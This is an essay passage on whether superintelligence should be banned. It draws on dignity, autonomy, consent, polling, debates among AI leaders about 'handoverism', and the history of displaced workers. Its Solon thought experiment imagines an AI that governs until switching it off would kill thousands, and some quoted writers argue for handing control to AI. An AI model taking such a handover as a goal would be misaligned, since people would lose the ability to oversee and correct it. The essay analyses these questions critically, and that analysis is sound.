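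But people defer to much weaker machines. The Catholic Herald mentions Habsora, an AI system that Israel uses to identify bombing targets in Gaza much faster than people could. A ban on superintelligence would not cover it. It makes more sense to restrict the use of AI in grave decisions, however intelligent the machine is. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports one such proposal, made after a conference at the Vatican in July 2026. Nobel laureates and other experts called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control and launch nuclear weapons, so that people keep meaningful control of them.

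### What Pope Leo XIV has asked for

Leo XIV published his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), in May 2026. He drew on it heavily on 30 October in an address to AI scientists, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026). He quoted a passage in which he wrote that so-called artificial intelligences have no body or experience, and do not know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Like Vallor, he therefore rejects the idea that they could rival people in what matters most.

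He told the scientists that some decisions must never be handed to machines, and that decisions about life, liberty and the use of force need human control that is "effective, informed and responsible". He warned that a person named on a target list or in a border database may become a mere piece of data. He said AI must therefore be "disarmed", a word he took from the encyclical, and encouraged states to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

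That was the only ban he requested, even though he had an ideal audience for another, since the institute behind the Statement had co-sponsored the meeting. *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the encyclical itself as a call for robust regulation and for developers to put the common good before profit. According to a Vatican text (2026), he told Catholic legislators in August that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely".

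Supporters of a ban can still draw on the October address. Leo XIV said that AI's future is not predetermined and that people have a responsibility to refuse some of its applications when necessary. He also called a reliable system that serves people more valuable than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. The second description could easily fit superintelligence, though his point is mostly about safety. But he also quoted his encyclical's claim that justice now includes access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical care and knowledge. A Catholic could accept all of this and either support or oppose a ban.

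### Cloning and autonomous weapons

Governments have banned a technology on grounds of dignity before. In 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights. Its Article 11 rules out practices "contrary to human dignity", such as reproductive human cloning. The declaration is not binding, but a 1998 Council of Europe protocol against human cloning binds the states that ratified it. Many countries have made reproductive cloning a crime, and nobody is known to have cloned a person.

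The bans on human cloning are encouraging for supporters of a ban on superintelligence. Lawmakers acted before the technology existed, partly because they thought it degrading, and scientists accepted the limit. But cloning was also easy to ban for other reasons. It was obviously dangerous. The Scottish researchers who created Dolly the sheep in 1996 needed 277 attempts to produce one live lamb, and no responsible doctor would have tried that with human babies. Few people wanted a clone, and no large industry depended on making them. We can't tell whether concern for dignity alone would have been enough, and we couldn't tell from a ban on superintelligence that passed mainly for safety either.

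In 2001 France and Germany tried to go further by proposing a binding UN treaty against reproductive cloning. The United States and some other governments insisted that it also cover the cloning of embryos for medical research, because they believed that embryos had dignity too. Britain and others thought the research might save lives. The treaty failed, and in 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity", by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it and continued the research. Everyone involved had appealed to dignity, but they could agree on a ban only where they already agreed about what dignity required and where nobody had to give up much.

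The campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, faces much more powerful opponents. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack "morality and mortality" and should therefore not have power of life and death over people. Human Rights Watch co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign the same year. The Human Rights Watch report *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) says the campaign wants a treaty to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others.

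Critics answer that killing someone with a landmine doesn't respect their dignity either, and that a soldier firing artillery at a village 20 kilometres away hardly weighs the worth of each person in it. That is true, but it may count more against landmines than in favour of autonomous weapons.

Thirteen years later, there is no treaty banning autonomous weapons. The 128 states that belong to the UN convention on inhumane weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028. Governments that expect a technology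 to help them win wars have so far put military advantage ahead of dignity, and many expect superintelligence to be more useful than any drone.

### Whether dignity is too vague to support a law

Some philosophers and scientists would prefer that legislators stop using the word "dignity". The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003) that in medicine it means nothing more than respect for persons and their autonomy, so we should talk about those instead. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Stupidity of Dignity* (2008) that ideas of what is undignified vary between cultures and that people willingly trade dignity for other things, as when they agree to a colonoscopy. He also thought that governments could use dignity to justify almost any restriction, including on research that would cure people.

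Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism, earned his living by letting people in French nightclubs throw him onto a mattress. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a mayor's ban on the show because it offended human dignity. Wackenheim argued before the UN Human Rights Committee that dignity consisted in having a job and that the ban had taken away his job, but he lost. Both sides had appealed to dignity, and the word alone could not settle which was right. A ban on superintelligence could produce a similar dispute, with some people defending the dignity of work and others the dignity of people whom machines would free from bad work.

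However, courts have sometimes used dignity to reach a definite answer. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects if it killed them to save people on the ground. Macklin's substitute, autonomy, doesn't explain this very well, because the judges would not let the state assume that passengers had consented to the risk by boarding. Legal systems also cope with other vague words, such as "cruel" and "reasonable", whose meaning judges work out case by case.

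A statute against superintelligence wouldn't need to mention dignity. Developers would need to know what "superintelligence" meant, which is hard to define, but they could obey the law without any opinion about human worth. The objection that dignity is vague therefore applies more to the reasons for a ban than to its text. Supporters can answer much of this objection by saying which kind of dignity they mean and how a machine would damage it. Once they do, most of their examples call for rules about employment, training data or official decisions rather than a ban. The exception is the fear that machines will surpass us at everything. Only a ban could prevent that outcome, and people differ widely in how strongly they fear it. Voters could decide to respect that fear without proving that everyone ought to share it, as they did with cloning. The ban's authority would then come more from their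 consent than from any theory of dignity.

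## Autonomy, self-government and public consent

Many supporters of a ban say that superintelligence would take decisions away from people. They may mean decisions about their own lives or about their country's laws. They may also mean that a few companies are building the technology without asking anyone else. People often combine these complaints, but each leads to a different argument.

Personal autonomy, self-government and consent are different things. A dictatorship may let a woman choose her job, husband and religion but give her no say in its laws, so she has personal autonomy without self-government. In a democracy that assigned everyone a job by majority vote, she would share in self-government but have little personal autonomy. If engineers build a dam above her village without asking her, she can still run her own life and vote, but she has not consented to the danger.

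People lose autonomy or self-government only if superintelligence changes how they live or how their country is governed. The objection about consent is that nobody has the right to expose everyone to such a change without their agreement, even if it turns out well. Anyone who objects only to the lack of consent should stop objecting once people agree. A defender of self-government might still object, because a people can vote to give up its power.

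### A ruler whose advice is always good

In a thought experiment, a benevolent superintelligence called Solon governs better than any parliament. It drafts the laws and advises any citizen who asks. Parliament can reject its drafts and citizens can ignore its advice, but Solon serves people's own goals so well that nobody ever has a sensible reason to refuse, and after thirty years hardly anyone does.

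Maria, a nurse, asks whether she should retrain as a teacher. Solon explains why she would regret it, and she stays in nursing. She has not obviously lost anything, since she might have taken the same advice from a wise friend.

The answer depends partly on what autonomy is. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) summarises several theories. On the procedural theory, people are autonomous when they act on desires they want to have, whatever those desires are. Maria is autonomous in this sense because she wants to follow good advice. On the Kantian theory, autonomy means acting on universal moral principles instead of desires, so Maria is not autonomous if she obeys Solon without thinking about right and wrong for herself. On relational theories, autonomy depends on a person's relationships, so Maria may lose some of it if she stops talking her problems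 over with her sister.

A more practical worry is that someone who relies on a superintelligence's advice will forget how to make decisions. A person who hasn't weighed up a hard choice for thirty years can't easily tell good advice from bad, so her freedom to reject it is of little use.

A ban on superintelligence would hardly prevent this, though. People already ask chatbots about their careers and marriages, and they can stop thinking for themselves even if the chatbot doesn't outperform every human. Refusing AI can already put workers at a disadvantage. *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that programmers who opt out of AI coding tools will lose their jobs because colleagues who use them will outperform them. The paper gives no figures, but employers could create this pressure with the software they have now. Personal autonomy is a good reason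 to regulate how companies design AI advisers and how employers impose AI on their staff, but it does little to support a ban on superintelligence.

### Living at another's mercy

Solon could do much more damage to self-government. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that being free means living without a master. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but he is still unfree, because the master could stop him at any moment without having to answer for it.

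On this view, what matters is what Solon could do, however well it treats people. They are at its mercy if it runs the police, the courts and the power stations too. As long as people run these themselves, they can ignore Solon or switch it off, and it has little more power over them than a good newspaper columnist.

A kind master may turn cruel, but engineers might build Solon so that it never would. A machine that can't abuse its power is arguably no more a master than the weather is. But people would need good evidence that Solon was such a machine, and would need it again after every update. Anyone able to alter Solon would also have a master's power over everyone else.

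Defenders of Solon can also reply that delegating a decision is a use of autonomy. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate is sensibly directing her own life. The Bank of England has set British interest rates since the late 1990s, and few people think Britain stopped governing itself when politicians handed over that decision.

But Parliament could take that power back with an ordinary Act, so the harm in delegating it may depend on whether people can reverse the decision. If Parliament had to renew Solon's powers every five years, and civil servants ran the country without Solon for one month a year to stay in practice, citizens would govern themselves about as much as before and would probably have better laws.

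Now suppose that Parliament keeps the right to dismiss Solon, but nobody has practised balancing the electricity grid or supplying the hospitals for forty years. No human being knows how to do these things any more, so switching Solon off would kill thousands of people. In the original story, people accepted Solon's advice because it was good, but here they would have to accept it even if it became bad, although no law has taken away their rights.

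Finally, suppose that 90 per cent of citizens vote to make Solon's rule permanent. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom does not entitle anyone to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that was the reason for letting him choose. The same seems true of a people that votes never to vote again, and its children would never have had a vote at all. Countries do bind later generations to some extent, as Germany's constitution does by putting certain principles beyond amendment, but democracy is one of the principles it protects.

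This suggests a milder law that forbids irrevocable delegation but allows superintelligence itself. Adewumi and colleagues propose something similar. They accept AI systems that act autonomously but want responsible human oversight of them, with no end date.

Such a rule might be hard to keep. A country that ran its ministries without Solon for a month each year could fall behind one that didn't, and its government would be tempted to shorten the month. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that every plan Mowshowitz knows for living with superintelligence either hands control to it, is at least as bad, or is so unstable that it would collapse. The only other option he sees is not to build it. He discusses a more hopeful proposal from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who thinks people could stay in charge by monitoring AI systems and keeping well-behaved ones ahead of dangerous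 ones. But Barak thinks people will fail to do this on the present course, and Mowshowitz points out that Barak's plan would need a cap on the speed of AI progress that Barak doesn't know how to set.

If Mowshowitz is right, a ban may be the only way to keep self-government. But his forecast depends on competition between countries, and a treaty that required them all to set aside the same amount of time for human decisions might remove the pressure he fears.

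### When no payment is enough

Governments often compensate people who lose from a harmful change, and economic theory gives this approach some support. According to the second welfare theorem, a government can, under certain conditions, achieve any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets. An outcome is efficient if no change would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

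Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, adds autonomy rights to this theorem. Let *x* stand for the goods that a person has and *a* for her autonomy rights, which might include the right to vote a government out. Now alter one of those rights and call the new set *a′*. The right is "non-fungible" if there is no package of goods *t* that would leave her indifferent between

(*x*, *a*) and (*x* + *t*, *a′*).

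Suppose a new airport would ruin a woman's quiet evenings. She would refuse £500 a year to put up with it and gladly accept £5,000, and at £2,000 she doesn't mind either way. Her quiet evenings are therefore fungible. If no sum at all would make up for losing her vote, her vote is not. (Strictly, Perrier's definition excludes only an exact tie, so it would also cover a right that she was happy to lose at any price. The argument needs the case in which she would always refuse.)

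Perrier proves that if an efficient outcome includes a non-fungible right and no rule protects that right, prices and payments alone cannot produce that outcome. Money can buy a person more goods but can't supply the missing right, and by definition, no quantity of goods is equivalent to a non-fungible right.

If self-government is a right of this kind, no basic income or share in the machines could compensate people for losing it to Solon. A direct remedy would have to protect the right itself. This wouldn't make a ban necessary, and Perrier does not propose one. A law that kept Solon's powers revocable might be enough.

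The theorem also doesn't establish that anyone has such a right. Millions of people have moved to Gulf states where they will probably never vote, so they do seem willing to trade political rights for higher pay. But most of them remain citizens of another country and can go home. They have given up self-government for a few years, which is weak evidence of what they would accept in exchange for losing it permanently.

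Perrier's other conditions make compensation look even more fragile. A settlement can fail if an AI system changes what people want after they have received the money. If Solon made Maria content with her loss by altering her values, her contentment would not be evidence that the payment was fair. The authorities must also be able to tell a real right from an imitation, such as a free parliamentary vote among options that all lead to the same result. That would be especially hard in what Perrier calls a superintelligent economy, where some AI system's abilities far exceed what the institutions governing it can check and respond to.

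### What AI leaders say about handing over control

Some people who build AI expect a future like life under Solon. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a conversation with a man at one of the big AI laboratories who expected a superintelligence, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He didn't want this, but he thought it better than extinction and saw no other option.

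The belief that people should entrust their future to AI is now called "handoverism". Teslo's main example is an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagines a godlike AI that people are convinced is fully aligned, meaning that its goals fit human values. He writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that anyone could establish the AI's benevolence in the first place. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) summarises the further objections that people who gave up oversight could not know whether the AI stayed benevolent, and that a permanent transfer could prevent later generations from shaping their own choices.

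Alexander's condition partly answers this, because if people could be sure of the AI, they would have little reason to fear abuse. But they would still have lost the power to change their minds. Pettit's theory explains why that loss matters, though someone who cares only about how well people live may not think it matters much.

In her essay, Teslo calls for more people to join the debate, not for a ban. But Mowshowitz also quotes her as saying that some people in San Francisco want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own; a ban could be that force.

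Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard to reject what he calls the "silent consensus", the expectation that machines will end up running society (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He said people in the industry "share the intuition that it is inevitable", though they don't agree that this future is good. In the published version, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which gives his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's, he adds that governments will probably make much of their AI policy during one emergency after another. That would leave them little time to ask what sort of society they want.

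The disagreement became a public quarrel on 25 November. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cites earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in February that people should want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He has also said that people will often want to "stay in charge", even where an AI would make better decisions.

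His rivals had been criticising this outlook without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it clearly desirable in many cases to let it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different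 in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, now at Microsoft, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

Not everyone accepted the denial. The Straits Times notes in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Williams cites Teslo's rough estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Mowshowitz, however, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and calls the original report's framing uncharitable.

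All of these executives oppose letting AI govern, at least in public. They disagree about which tasks it should do, but enough separate tasks can add up to governing. If Solon drafts a pension law and then a hospital budget, and Parliament passes both because it found nothing wrong with the last thousand drafts, Solon ends up governing without anyone having decided that it should. Amodei's distinction works well for a self-driving car, because the passenger still picks the destination, but it works badly for an AI that distributes income, because deciding who deserves what is a large part of government.

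None of them asked for a ban on superintelligence, but Amodei said it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself, and to slow or stop some uses of AI to reduce job disruption.

### Building it without asking

The argument from consent doesn't depend on Solon's behaviour at all. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," Anthony Aguirre complained in the press release that Hardin wrote for the Statement. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, similarly accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". The argument runs:

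1. Nobody may impose a grave and irreversible change on other people without their consent.
2. Anyone who built superintelligence would impose such a change on everyone.
3. Most people have not consented.

Therefore, nobody may build superintelligence until people have consented.

This fits the Statement's demand for public buy-in unusually well. Income support and labour law could not substitute for it, because they would not give anyone the chance to refuse.

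The complaint also applies to developers with good intentions. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises a plan that Alexander wants to keep as an option, in which the more responsible AI companies would build dangerous systems first, then use their lead to make them safe. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering race for power, because in both cases a small group decides it is the good side and speeds ahead.

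The first premise is hard to defend as it stands, because it would rule out most of modern life. People routinely impose serious changes on each other without their consent. There was no world vote on electricity, the internet or the car, and road traffic kills more than a million people a year.

A supporter of a ban can point to real differences between superintelligence and cars. Cars spread through millions of separate purchases over several decades, which gave towns time to set speed limits and close streets. A few companies could build a superintelligence within years, and a farmer in Ghana who never used it would still live in an economy it had transformed. The closest precedent is the atomic bomb, which the American government built in secret and everyone has had to live with since, and few people consider that a good model for introducing a technology.

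It is less certain whether superintelligence would be irreversible. A government can close a data centre, and Parliament could dismiss the revocable version of Solon. But rival companies and countries would still know how to build another superintelligence.

An opponent might also say that people have consented through their representatives, who could have stopped the companies and so far have not. This argument is reasonable for Americans, but it doesn't apply to people in most other countries, who have no vote where the leading companies are based.

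### What the polls measure

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban, has polled Americans about it at least twice. In its survey of about 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. A person could reject unregulated development and still want superintelligence soon, under strict rules, so the two figures don't show how many people are for and against superintelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone outside the 5 per cent as an opponent, including anyone who was unsure.

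The later poll is better evidence because it includes a choice between two opposing positions. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. When asked whether superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it "safely and controllably, with strong public support", 69 per cent agreed, 9 per cent disagreed and 22 per cent took neither side. Voters also preferred, by 77 per cent to 11, that people decide what to delegate to AI and keep the ability to stop it, rather than give AI more independence to gain speed and scale.

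The question's wording matters more than its margin of error, which was 4.7 points against a lead of 60. A prohibition "until" something is safe is hard to oppose, and the question did not mention any drawback, such as slower medical research. In another question, voters preferred a vision of AI that combined human control with privacy, corporate accountability and protection for children over one that combined fast progress with light rules, by 80 per cent to 10. But a voter who cared only about protecting children would also have chosen the first vision.

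The two surveys don't show that support for a ban rose from 64 to 69 per cent, because they asked different questions, and one covered all adults while the other covered likely voters. The results also don't show why people supported a ban, since people who fear extinction or losing their jobs would all have answered yes. Both surveys covered only Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the people superintelligence would affect.

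Castro mentions other recent polling showing substantial public concern about AI and data centres, but people can be very worried about AI without wanting to ban anything. Still, even if the wording greatly inflated the result, a lead of 69 to 9 makes it hard to believe that Americans have tacitly consented.

### Public buy-in as a condition or a veto

Requiring every person's consent would let a single objector block superintelligence for ever. A majority is a more reasonable test, but the Statement doesn't specify a majority of whom, or how large. A drug company knows which trials its product has to pass, whereas an AI company could not know when it had "strong public buy-in". Whoever interpreted that condition would in effect have a veto.

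A clear procedure would solve much of this problem, and there are precedents. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some genetic engineering experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of local residents to study them. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the work under safety rules, and the council agreed. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to open its first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf. About 50.5 per cent voted no, and the station never opened. Both decisions could have gone the other way, so requiring public consent was not a disguised ban in either place.

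People may be too suspicious of things they have never seen. Many found in vitro fertilisation repugnant before the first birth in 1978, and it soon became an ordinary treatment. If doctors had needed public approval first, some couples might have waited years for a child. But doctors could try the treatment on a few volunteers, let everyone see the results and stop if they were bad. Developers probably could not test superintelligence on so small a scale.

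A ban also binds people who would consent to superintelligence today, such as patients hoping for a cure. That is a reason to ask the public regularly, though not to reject public buy-in, since majorities bind minorities in every democracy. The American bill would make the ban permanent and has no provision for regularly asking the public.

AI could help people decide whether to allow superintelligence. *Building Political Superintelligence*, by a political economist who runs a laboratory that builds prototypes for new forms of self-governance, presents AI as a chance to reinvent how people govern themselves. Voters could use such tools to question experts' claims or find out what a treaty would mean for their town. But companies seeking permission could use similar tools to persuade voters, so a fair vote would at least need advisers that those companies did not control.

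## Whether older harms should be treated directly instead

Several prominent critics of the AI industry think people who fear for their jobs should demand better unemployment benefits, stronger unions or a share in AI companies instead of a ban on superintelligence. People lost their livelihoods, obeyed bosses they couldn't challenge and suffered humiliation at work long before AI existed, and these critics blame politics and economics more than technology. If they are right, the argument for a ban fails at its fourth premise, that no milder measure would work as well.

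### The case for direct remedies

Their argument runs:

1. Job loss, domination at work and indignity come from economic and political arrangements older than AI.
2. A ban on superintelligence would leave those arrangements in place.
3. Direct remedies would reduce the harms whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence.

Therefore, governments should use direct remedies instead of a ban.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders give the clearest version of this argument in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026). They imagine a doctor with an AI assistant. She could use the time it saves to listen to her patients, or her managers could give her five times as many patients and fire four other doctors. The software is the same either way, so the outcome depends on market incentives. They quote the science-fiction writer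 Ted Chiang, who said in 2021 that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". They oppose pausing AI research or data-centre construction. Instead, they want governments to tax and redistribute AI profits, enforce antitrust law strongly and make companies answer to more than just their majority shareholders.

In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan is more concerned with people whom machines already manage. In Amazon's warehouses, he writes, handheld devices set workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind. He thinks talk of superintelligence draws attention away from these workers, and that "each of these present harms could be addressed through collective action", such as unions negotiating rules for management by algorithm. But he also suggests international agreements could limit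 the most dangerous AI research, so he does not reject every prohibition.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer direct remedies for a different reason: they expect change to be slow. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argues that nothing an AI company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Writing code, for example, was only about a third of a software engineer's job, and somebody still has to work out what the customer needs and take responsibility for the result. He also found that AI agents became much more accurate over about two years, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

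Narayanan thought in July that AI was nowhere near the great leaps of human scientific invention, a claim that is less convincing now that AI systems have proved famous conjectures. His argument about jobs has held up better because it depends on how fast organisations change. But that argument may not extend to superintelligence, which would by definition also be better than people at working out what customers need.

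In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain that some of the industry's strongest critics share its leaders' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They say these critics therefore focus on slowing the technology, when much of the work lies in reforming institutions. Kapoor and his co-authors accept, however, that slowing change "can buy valuable time". A reviewer for Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as labour displacement.

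All of these writers could be right about direct remedies without showing that a ban is unnecessary, because a government could both ban superintelligence and improve its labour laws. If the wiring in an old house overheats whenever the tenant uses the kettle and the toaster together, the landlord should replace it, but until he does, the tenant shouldn't plug in an industrial oven. To defeat the case for a ban, critics have to show that direct remedies would deal with the extra harm from superintelligence about as well as a ban would. The best evidence is how people fared after earlier shocks and how much the remedies helped them.

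### Handloom weavers and Luddites

English handloom cotton weavers earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 but less than 100 by 1820, according to Knowable Magazine. In two Lancashire towns, weaving families' earnings halved in the five years from 1814. These figures are not adjusted for changes in prices, but Acemoglu and Johnson report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even though cotton became one of Britain's largest industries.

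Much of the early fall in handloom weavers' pay came from the large number of people who had taken up weaving and from the slump after the Napoleonic Wars. In 1820, Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, against more than 200,000 handloom weavers. By 1833 there were about 100,000 power looms, and the handloom trade never recovered.

Politics also made things worse. Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799 and 1800, and in 1808 it rejected a minimum wage for weavers, hardly any of whom could vote. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that productivity growth is unlikely to raise wages when workers cannot push for their share. This supports the claim that older arrangements cause much of the harm. It is less encouraging about direct remedies, since Parliament refused the one the weavers asked for.

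The Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, mostly had specific complaints. In Nottinghamshire they attacked the knitting frames of employers who cut wages or made shoddy stockings, and often left other frames alone. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers, made frame-breaking punishable by death and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, and the machines stayed in use.

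### Towns that lost their factories to Chinese imports

In a more recent shock, displaced workers could vote and claim benefits. American imports from China grew rapidly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated that this competition eliminated up to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. Trade caused these losses, not automation, but a furniture maker whose factory closes has much the same problem in either case.

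Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, used records from 2000 to 2019 to follow both the affected places and the workers who lived there. After 2010 the places gained more jobs than they had lost, although the share of their population in work stayed low. They found that young adults and immigrants starting their first American jobs accounted for almost all of this apparent recovery. Few former factory workers moved into the new industries. Most stayed in the labour force and in the same towns as they aged, and they never fully made up their lost earnings.

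*Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Song, 2014) compared workers in industries heavily exposed to trade with similar workers in less exposed ones. Between 1992 and 2007, the heavily exposed workers earned less in total, by 46 per cent of their annual pay at the start of the period. For someone who began on $40,000 a year, that is a loss of $18,400 over the whole period.

The US government had a programme for workers hurt by trade but barely used it. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that in areas exposed to Chinese imports, federal disability payments rose by more than thirty times as much as payments from that programme. Some people who had lost their jobs were effectively retiring on disability benefits. Supporters of direct remedies can argue that the government hardly tried them, but supporters of a ban can reply that it would probably do no better next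 time.

### Laws against labour-saving machines

Governments have sometimes tried to protect workers by banning machines, with mixed results. In the early 1550s the English Parliament banned gig mills, which raised the nap on woollen cloth, but manufacturers used them anyway. When cloth workers demanded in the early 1800s that the courts enforce the law, Parliament suspended it and then repealed it in 1809.

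The ribbon loom, which wove many ribbons at once, met more determined resistance. A German imperial edict banned it in 1685, and the emperor renewed the ban in 1719. But manufacturers in Basel, outside his control, had already adopted the loom and built a rich industry on it. Saxony openly allowed the loom in 1765.

English farm workers had more success in 1830, when they destroyed hundreds of threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. The courts sentenced many of them to transportation to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and that no other machine-breaking movement of the century was as effective.

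New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol, in force since 1949, is one of the longest-lasting bans. Legislators cited fire safety, but the law has preserved thousands of attendants' jobs of the kind that self-service eliminated almost everywhere else in the country.

The New Jersey law works partly because drivers have to buy petrol where their cars are. Ribbons are easy to transport, so merchants could buy them from Basel, and software is even easier to transport. The ribbon and petrol laws also banned the machines that took people's work. A ban on superintelligence would not do that if it left System A, the cheap remote worker, legal.

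### Retraining and wage insurance

The United States has tested retraining for longer than most countries. Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for workers hurt by trade, began in 1962 and paid for training and longer unemployment benefits. Officials did not approve any petitions from workers until 1969.

In 2012 Schochet and colleagues evaluated the programme for the Department of Labor by comparing participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,000 less than the comparison group. They had spent many months in classrooms instead of working, and the training had not yet made up for it.

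*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Investigators decided which groups of dismissed workers qualified for help, and some were more lenient than others, so whether a group got help depended partly on luck. This makes the comparison fairer than one between people who chose training and people who didn't. Over ten years, those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total, but the yearly gain shrank to nothing by the end of the decade.

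Wage insurance has a better record. Under the same programme, workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. A welder whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years. The insurance paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower spending on other benefits.

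Congress nevertheless let Trade Adjustment Assistance begin to shut down in July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

These results suggest that governments can do a lot about displacement if they choose to, but the same policies are little help with obsolescence. A course in nursing is useless if hospitals no longer employ nurses, and wage insurance pays nothing to a welder who can't find another job.

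### Cash payments and public funds

Cash would still help people if there were no jobs. The largest recent American trial, by the research organisation OpenResearch, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. In results published in 2024, those who received the larger payments worked a little over an hour less a week than the comparison group. They felt less stressed in the first year, but this benefit had faded by the second.

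Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, and let them keep it if they found work. Recipients worked slightly more than other unemployed people and reported in a survey that they were more satisfied with their lives, though fewer than a third of those contacted responded.

Neither trial resembles a world in which human work is obsolete, because the participants lived among people with jobs, could look for one themselves and knew that the money would stop. The trials give good reason to think that cash does not make most people idle, but they cannot show how a whole country would live on it, or whether it would give people the sense of being useful that paid work gave the Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh.

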